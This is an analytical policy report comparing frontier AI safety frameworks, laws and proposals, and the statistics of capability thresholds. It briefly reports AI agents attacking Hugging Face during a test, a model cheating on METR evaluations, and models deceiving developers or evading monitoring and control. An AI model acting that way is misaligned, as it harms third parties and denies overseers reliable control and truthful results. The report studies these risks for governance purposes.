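Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit about which evidence counts at each level. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but not severe. That version was still the newest at the end of July.

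The part of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* that comes closest to a planned change of method concerns instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model with this ability might work out that it should avoid oversight. The company began to address this in February 2025, to prepare for a system that deliberately undermines human control. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025, had two exploratory levels. At the first, monitoring could still be adequate protection. At the second, the model could undermine control even when monitored, and the company had only research to offer in place of monitoring.

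Version 3.1 no longer has these two levels. Much of the first survives in a new Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. A model reaches it when it knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at getting round basic oversight, that without extra protections "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The higher levels in the same category now concern AI research. What the company must establish before release depends on the level:

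| Level reached | What makes the risk acceptable |
|---|---|
| None | The model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Protections reduce the risk enough, or the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies |
| A CCL for AI research | Protections reduce the risk enough, with a safety case as further support |

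The first row is an inability argument. In the second, Google can rely on either safeguards or the model's good conduct alone. In the third, it can no longer rely on good conduct alone, though it still considers the model's tendencies when it judges the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue that a model is trustworthy only after control arguments had failed. Google accepts trustworthiness as sufficient at the lower level and requires protections at the higher one. That order makes sense if a mistake at the lower level would do less harm. But propensity evaluations are no more reliable when the stakes are smaller, and they are most likely to give misleading results for a model that is good at stealth.

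The thresholds also differ in their burden of proof. A model reaches the stealth level when Google *cannot rule out* a danger. Less informative tests therefore lead to more caution, because more models will reach the level. A model reaches the first level for AI research only when Google has already used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Bad measurement leads to less caution in this case, and even with perfect measurement, Google would find out only after the acceleration had begun.

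Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to warn it when a model may reach a CCL before its next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google investigates, and it may change the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. A company has to be able to correct false alarms, but if it can change the threshold after each alert, it needs to explain why the old one was wrong.

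Google's framework requires less before release. For weapons, hacking and manipulation, Google has to show that deployment protections are good enough only before giving outsiders access. For stealth and AI research, it also has to do so before risky internal use, but not before further development. A separate requirement to secure the model's weights applies during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and it isn't clear whether Google's wording would count a similar test as risky internal use.

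The GovAI commentary welcomes the new lower levels but calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague", because it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached it. It makes a similar complaint about the weapons levels, where the main difference is that the lower level refers to "significant" harm and the upper to "severe" harm, and the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice.

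### How outsiders graded the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found the same vagueness across the industry. They turned practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, in four groups, and gave 12 companies' frameworks a percentage score on each criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasons and a suggested improvement.

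Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The middle column below is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Protections | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
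| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The companies could therefore triple the median score by copying one another. The combined score is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, the part that includes setting thresholds. Copying would help least there, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet.

Stelling and colleagues wanted each threshold to state a measurable level of risk and the measurable level of protection required once that risk is reached. In an invented example, if a model gives attackers a 4% chance of success, its safeguards must stop 99.5% of them. To calculate the required protection, a company must first decide how much harm it will tolerate. Every company scored below 25% on defining this tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check.

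The scores measure what companies have written, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They graded the frameworks before Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 came out, so the ranking may have changed. However, Google's "significant" and "severe" are the same kind of wording they criticised.

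### Why companies rely on judgement

All three companies admit that these decisions depend heavily on human judgement, and they give similar reasons. Google DeepMind writes that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also can't always predict which protections will suit future models. OpenAI uses automated tests because its models now improve often, sometimes without a major new training run. It uses slower expert studies to check that those tests measure the right things.

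Anthropic gave the most specific reason when it introduced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials didn't settle the question, because their results were ambiguous and they took so long that stronger models were available before they finished.

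This is a good reason not to let a single score decide, but it doesn't explain why the judgement should be so hard for others to check. Stelling and colleagues object that companies use phrases like "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls that version clearly better than the previous one. It still objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

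A company could answer much of this criticism and still keep its flexibility. Before testing a model, it could publish which results would change its decision, as Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to do for Mythos 5.2. It could also name the person who decides and let someone outside the company see the evidence. Outsiders have started to see evidence through Anthropic's conditional outside reviews and the four organisations now assessing OpenAI from within. These assessors can report that they disagree, but the companies still decide whether to release a model.

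Companies' judgement is under the most pressure when it depends on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker protections if equally capable models with few protections are already available, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm that the situation has changed, to say so publicly, and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

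Total risk can rise even when each company reasons correctly, because each can justify a release with weak safeguards by pointing to another company's. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the whole industry in this way. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that pausing work on its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have since proposed rules that would apply to all the laboratories.

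## What do laws and proposed rules require once a threshold is crossed?

Some laws already apply to every leading developer, but they mostly use thresholds to decide which models a developer must evaluate, and leave the method to the developer. Proposals from autumn 2026 would go further. One would require a different kind of evidence above a threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold's level.

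The main laws are the European Union's AI Act (2024), California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act (2025). The EU also has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | Measure and number | What changes above the line | Does the method of evaluation change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | The provider must evaluate the model, reduce risks and report incidents | No |
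| Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each company defines | The company must justify accepting the risk | Partly, because the company must test any safeguards it relies on |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, and $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | The developer must publish a safety framework and follow it | The company decides |
| RAISE Act | The same two numbers | Similar duties | The company decides |

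### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do serious harm across the EU. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish case by case, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating training data.

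The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it above the threshold.

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering. Providers of models below the threshold mainly have to document their models, publish a summary of the training data, and respect copyright.

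The EU AI Act requires the evaluation to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It doesn't set different methods for weaker and stronger models, so crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute creates a duty to evaluate but doesn't change the method.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In most cases this would be an inability argument, and the burden of making it is on the provider. The argument should become easier to make over time, because the legal test compares a model with the best ones available, and a model just above the 10²⁵ threshold falls further behind them every year if the threshold stays the same. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act, and it can designate a model below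 the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### Tiers in the Code of Practice

The Code is more detailed about method. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define risk tiers for four hazards: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although a company can add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

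That last condition is awkward for OpenAI, which rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, because its Preparedness Framework has no tier above Critical. To satisfy the Code, OpenAI would need to describe a further tier, in that framework or elsewhere.

Under the Code, the more a decision to accept a risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the company must test whether the safeguard works and whether anyone could get round it. A company that relies on classifiers therefore has much more of this testing to do than one that argues its model lacks the dangerous capability. The Code doesn't set separate tests for models below and above a tier, so the method changes gradually as the company's argument changes, and a model near a tier may need evidence both that it lacks the capability and that its safeguards work.

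Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation. Their model reports must describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Mowshowitz found something close to this missing from Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2, where it was unclear what result would have changed the outcome.

A company can do less testing if its new model is no more capable than a reference model. The reference model must normally have had a full assessment, which keeps small gains from adding up unnoticed over a chain of comparisons.

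All this makes the Code stricter about evidence than the other existing rules. But the company still sets the tiers, and it could set one far too high even if the tier is measurable.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a basic report when they release a new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

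SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways, which cover both misuse and unauthorised action: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

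California's law requires the developer's framework to explain how the company sets the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't supply thresholds or prescribe tests. The state can fine the company up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. This gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to break than precise ones.

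For SB 53, Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that a company will, if necessary, file one document for the law and keep a different one "for real". He doubts anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game.

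California's reporting rules define a "critical safety incident" to include injury or death from loss of control of a model. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring it out. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the attack would probably have to meet the deception rule to count, and lawyers could argue over each part of that rule.

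*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed framework for American regulation, raises a similar concern about the phrase "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the "critical" incidents that companies have to report still had no settled definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

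The removed ban would have stopped developers from releasing a model without evidence that the remaining risk was reasonable. Neither state's current law requires that evidence. Both laws require developers to assess the risk, disclose their approach and follow it, but set no maximum level of risk.

### Is compute a good first filter?

All three laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. Heim and Koessler defend this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is roughly correlated with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and spending. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out small companies and most academic researchers. Heim and Koessler recommend compute as an initial filter to identify models for closer examination, but they think it is too crude a measure of risk to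 determine which protections a model needs.

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Better data and training methods let small models overtake large ones. One of her examples is Meta's small Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the older Falcon 180B. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama used about a fifth as much training compute. She also points out that a model can gain ability after training, for example by using software tools or more computation per question, and that a count of training compute leaves out these gains. If governments use compute at all, she wants a threshold that adjusts as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

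Heim and Koessler disagree with Hooker less than their papers' titles suggest, since they also accept that compute should be used alongside other measures. Later developments support Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the weaker GPT-4.5, and much of the progress in those years came from post-training and reasoning.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued since the AI Act came into force in August 2024, by December 2026 a developer could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 9 × 10²³, less than a tenth of the threshold. The figure would be a quarter of the threshold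 if halving took 14 months, and about a fiftieth if it took 5.

As developers buy more chips, a fixed threshold also starts to cover models that are far from the best. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Many of these models are no longer exceptional, and the threshold can miss an efficient model that is as capable as those the Act was written for.

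Compute still works reasonably well for selecting which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommended. A law that uses it this way may require tests of some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, though the Commission can correct some of the misses by designating models below the threshold. If a law also used 10²⁵ FLOP to decide when evaluators should stop testing whether models lack dangerous capabilities and start testing their safeguards, every model the threshold misclassified would also get the wrong kind of test.

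### What the proposals would change

In autumn 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement to test frontier models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, an executive order in June asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The government had finished its testing framework by the start of August but hadn't published it in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what standards the companies had to meet.

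Several proposals would replace this with binding rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later published more demanding principles. The same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits for the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

| Proposal | Measure | Number | What happens above the line | Evidence that would allow a developer to proceed |
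|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October | Foreseeable and imminent harm | More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The government can ask a court to block the model | None, unless the government makes its case |
| Amodei's waiting period | "Significantly greater capabilities" | None for capability; 60–90 days for the wait | The model can't help build more capable successors until the wait is over | None beyond waiting |
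| Amodei's capability thresholds | An agency would choose | None yet | The government blocks training or deployment | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other evaluations | None yet | Developers stop at the limit | Monitorability, for the first threshold |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ability beyond human intellect | None | A permanent ban | None |

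The ban comes closest to needing no evidence from evaluations, since no result would allow a developer to go ahead. But someone would still have to measure whether a model had passed human intellectual ability, and models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. Common Dreams (2026) reports that the bill would also pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation.

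### The draft bill of October

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft AI safety bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to prove to a federal court that a model's risk was foreseeable and imminent before the model could be blocked. The risk would also have to exceed the damage triggers in the table and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

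The draft's triggers closely resemble California's. California requires the developer to assess the risks they describe, whereas under the draft the government would have to win a case based on them, so uncertainty would favour release. Anthropic treated uncertainty the opposite way with Claude Opus 4, applying stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

Evaluators may also struggle to show that harm is "imminent." A capability evaluation can show that a model could help with a biological weapon, but not that anyone is about to use it for one. A propensity evaluation might come closer. The agents in the earlier example, which cause $5 billion in damage a year, start almost three attacks a day, so harm would be imminent in any ordinary sense. But each successful attack causes only $10 million in damage. If the draft counts each incident separately, as California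 does, no attack would come near the $1 billion trigger, and the government couldn't block the model on that ground.

The draft would also create a register of independent evaluators. A laboratory could pay its own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, the evaluation method and its quality would depend on competition for the business of laboratories that want to pass.

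Critics compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim thought the bill made it much easier to block a model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

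### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

The first three would mainly extend the duty to evaluate. Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models. Licensing these third parties would address one of the main objections to the October draft. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, similar to banking supervision.

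The government could block a release, or training and internal use, if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, but he doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports giving the government this power. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he expects contested judgements to be unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment science.

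The fourth principle uses a capability threshold but doesn't require a new kind of evidence. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Amodei doesn't define "significantly", so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether the restriction applied to a model.

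The wait would at least give evaluators some time. The trial with 153 novices ran for eight weeks, so a similar one would fit into 90 days, with about a month left for other work such as recruitment and analysis. SecureBio had only 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. But if the law specified only the length of the wait, a company could comply without learning anything new.

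Lifland estimates how much the wait would slow AI research, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. The uncertainty is wide, and these are median estimates:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every company | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, if a company keeps to it throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

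Anthropic has promised to try the 14-day version on each of its models that advances the frontier. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In Lifland's model, this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, although he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

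The fifth principle comes closest to legally requiring a change in evaluation method. Amodei considers limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but he would prefer to stop a company from training or deploying a model that has crossed a capability threshold "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A capability evaluation would determine whether a model had reached a threshold, and the company would then need evidence about the model's protections or conduct to continue training or deploying it.

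He leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. Defining "corresponding" would be harder than setting those values. For misuse, an agency could use the calculation in which a model that doubles an attacker's chance of success needs safeguards that stop 99.5% of attempts instead of 99%. For a model that acts by itself, the agency could require the rate of unauthorised attacks to halve. But it would have to measure both rates far more accurately than current tests allow, and there is no agreed amount of harm to hold constant for loss of control.

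Bullock called the essay very good but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of its ideas. The essay also differs from the draft in how it treats state law, since Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He adds that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm caused by its carelessness. That liability would apply at any capability level, so a developer whose model fell below every threshold in the law would still have a reason to test it.

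### OpenAI's monitorability condition

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a statement with two principles. OpenAI wants evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and it wants developers to show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before they pass each capability threshold. It favours using perplexity alongside other evaluations, although perplexity has weaknesses as a measure of finished models. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability.

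This is the clearest proposal for changing methods at a shared threshold. Evaluators would use one kind of test to measure a model's capabilities. Before letting developers go further, evaluators would have to establish that people can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. They can't determine this from a capability score.

OpenAI chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. If that continues, the condition will get harder to meet as the industry approaches the limit. A firm standard could then hold development back for a long time, and it would put great pressure on whoever decides what counts as sufficient.

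Monitorability mainly protects against a model acting without authorisation. It helps against misuse only if the developer can see what users are doing and stop them. Once anyone can download a model, a criminal can run it without the developer's monitors, however easy its reasoning is to read. A downloadable model with readable reasoning would still pass a threshold that tested only monitorability.

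OpenAI's statement calling for limits on AI leaves out most of what a rule would need. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't give the first limit, name who would check compliance or explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers should not cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that his example was a successor to current monitors of models' written reasoning, but that he didn't specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

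To be usable, a requirement for "sufficient" monitoring would need to specify at least a detection rate, a false alarm rate and the behaviour to detect. A monitor that catches 95% of serious misbehaviour might be good enough for agents in an isolated environment but inadequate for agents with access to company servers. Publishing such figures would let outsiders argue about whether 95% is enough, which they can't do when the requirement says only "sufficient".

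UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) identifies enforcement as the main difference between the two companies. Amodei wants Congress to give regulators power over every frontier company, while OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would play. OpenAI is more specific than Amodei about evidence but less specific about who could make a company produce it.

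### A number or a standard

Legislators who use thresholds must choose between setting a number and describing the evidence developers must provide. With a number such as 10²⁵ operations of training compute, a developer knows before training whether the law applies, and a court can check the arithmetic. But a number chosen for current models may not suit later ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's AI law every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

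A standard such as "sufficient safeguards" can apply to models that nobody foresaw when the law passed, and evaluators can meet it with better methods as they develop them. But two competent assessors can disagree about whether the same evidence meets it. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that this weakness is serious enough to rule out basing the pace of development on safety cases for now. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and regulators could favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety. The likely result would be that dangerous development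 was approved. Westover also warns that a rule might pause development for too long and wouldn't cover every danger. For example, a company with poor security could have its research stolen even if it never deployed a dangerous model.

He prefers limits that don't depend on judging a model's safety, such as barring AI models less than six months old from AI research, or capping the compute that companies use for it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how to check such a cap. Each company would log the purpose of every job and the hours of chip time it used. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute without a cap and 20% with one. They concede that a basic version of these checks wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

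A cap of this kind limits how fast capabilities grow, but it doesn't determine whether the next model is safe. A company could comply and still release a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. Westover's objection is strongest against using safety cases as the only limit on development. A law could both cap research and require evidence of safety before a release.

The EU already combines a number with a standard. The Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to select models, the Commission can revise that number, and the Code describes the evidence in terms that can cover new methods. Under Amodei's fifth principle, Congress would similarly write the standard and an agency would choose the thresholds. This seems better than putting a permanent number or an undefined word like "sufficient" into a statute, but it makes the law depend on whether the agency can do its job.

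The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If the deadline were 30 days, for example, CAISI could not finish an eight-week laboratory trial and would have to judge the model on faster, weaker tests.

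## What goes wrong at the boundary, and would another design avoid it?

Almost any test puts a model far from the threshold on the correct side. Near the threshold, evaluators can miss part of a model's risk, misread its scores or test it too late, and a developer has a reason to keep a model just below the threshold if crossing it is expensive. There may also be no working evaluation method for models above the threshold. These problems arise even if everyone agrees on where the threshold should be, but some designs handle them better than others.

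### Two failure mechanisms at once

Imagine that as models become more capable, they cause fewer disasters through error and more through their own unauthorised action. The obvious place to change methods is where the two risks are equal, because a different one is larger on each side. But that is also where a method that examines only the larger risk misses the most. If the two risks have probabilities a and b and are independent, the total is:

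total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The table uses invented chances of a disaster during a model's deployment.

| Capability | Through error | Through unauthorised action | Larger risk alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 16% | 1% | 16% | 16.8% |
| Below | 8% | 2% | 8% | 9.8% |
| At the threshold | 4% | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Above | 2% | 8% | 8% | 9.8% |
| Far above | 1% | 16% | 16% | 16.8% |

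An evaluator who looks only at the larger risk misses about a twentieth of the total at either end, but almost half at the threshold. A developer that tolerated a 5% risk would approve the model at the threshold, because it would estimate the risk at 4% when it is really almost 8%. If misuse by people added another 4% risk, the total would be 11.5%, and the evaluator would count only about a third of it. The total would be lower if the same event, such as a monitor failing, tended to cause several kinds of disaster.

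*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a real example from rocket launches. American rules used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A launch could meet all three limits with a combined risk of 90 in a million. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million on the combined risk.

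The same thing can happen with estimates of harm from AI. Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving Mythos Preview only to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion a year in harm from human attackers. In the earlier example, a company's agents do 10 million long tasks a year. They would add another $0.32 billion if they started an attack in about one in 156,000 tasks. At that rate, an evaluator who counted only the human attackers would report half the harm.

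### Scores on the wrong side

A capability score is an estimate from a sample of tasks, so it can be wrong by chance. If a model's true success rate is 45% and the threshold is 50%, a test of 100 tasks will wrongly place the model over the threshold 18% of the time if a score of exactly 50% counts as crossing, and 13% of the time if it doesn't. A model with a true rate of 55% is about as likely to score too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. A developer can make that mistake more likely by repeating the test with new tasks and reporting only the lowest score. With five runs, a 55% model has about an even chance of appearing to be below the threshold.

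Longer tests help, but not much for a model very close to the threshold:

| Tasks in the test | Chance of scoring 50% or more if the true rate is 45% | If the true rate is 49% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 46% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 27% |

The most realistic tests are the noisiest because each run is expensive, so evaluators do few of them. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports 3 of 10. The two counts may come from different runs, but if the threshold were 25%, GPT-5.5 would fall below it on the first count and above it on the second. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so ten runs aren't enough to show with confidence that it was better than GPT-5.5.

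Evaluators can allow for noise by adding a safety margin and acting at a score below the threshold. On 100 tasks, an alarm at 42% would catch a model with a true rate of 50% about 96% of the time. The margin also causes more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 40% would set off the alarm 38% of the time, and its developer would then have to pay for tests or protections that the model might not need.

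This margin covers only chance. Evaluators have no comparable formula for how large a margin poor elicitation requires.

### Models that improve between tests

If a company tests every six months, a model that is safely below the threshold at one test can be above it well before the next. The alarm therefore has to go off early enough to cover the growth in between:

alarm level = threshold / 2^(gap between tests / doubling time)

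Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of eight hours. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of 2.8 in six months, so an alarm has to be set at about 2.8 hours to go off six months before the threshold.

The right alarm level depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would lower the alarm to about 1.9 hours. Later estimates are longer. According to Help Net Security, AISI said METR's data showed a doubling roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gave about four months. AISI's own estimates of the doubling time for hacking fell from eight months to 4.7.

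| Doubling time | Alarm with tests every six months | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4.8 hours | 6.2 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 4.7 months | 3.3 hours | 5.1 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 4.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 89 days | 1.9 hours | 3.9 hours | 6.3 hours |

These estimates cover different skills and levels of reliability, so the table only shows how sensitive the alarm is to the assumed doubling time. A company that believed the eight-month estimate would have set its alarm at 4.8 hours. If the true doubling time was four months, a model just below that alarm could reach 13.5 hours by the next test. AISI said it was unclear whether the even better results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, so a company could not have corrected its alarm with much confidence.

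A company that wants the margin to last longer has to set the alarm much lower. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of progress, which at the four-month rate would put the alarm at one hour. Measurement error is another reason to set it lower. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and counted cheating as failure, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 3.5 times the estimate. Allowing for both that error and six months of growth would put the alarm at about 48 minutes.

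If a test is quick, running it more often is a better remedy than setting the alarm at a very low score. A company can run an automated benchmark every month, but not an eight-week laboratory trial. Neither remedy helps if the score stays at zero until it is too late, as it did on AISI's Zero Energy network. In that case, the margin has to be set on a measure that rises earlier, such as the number of steps completed.

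### Staying just below the threshold

Economists have studied a similar problem in taxation. A notch is a point at which the total tax bill jumps. Suppose people who earn up to 100,000 rupees pay 5% of their income, while people who earn more pay 10% of their whole income. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 95,000, and someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 90,900. A person has to earn more than about 105,600 to be better off than at the cutoff, so people who understand the rule should avoid the range in between. Many will report incomes just below the cutoff, which economists call bunching.

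At a kink, by contrast, only the rate on additional income changes. If the 10% rate applied only to income above 100,000, someone who earned 101,000 would keep 95,900. People would always keep more money by earning more, so they would have much less reason to stop at the cutoff.

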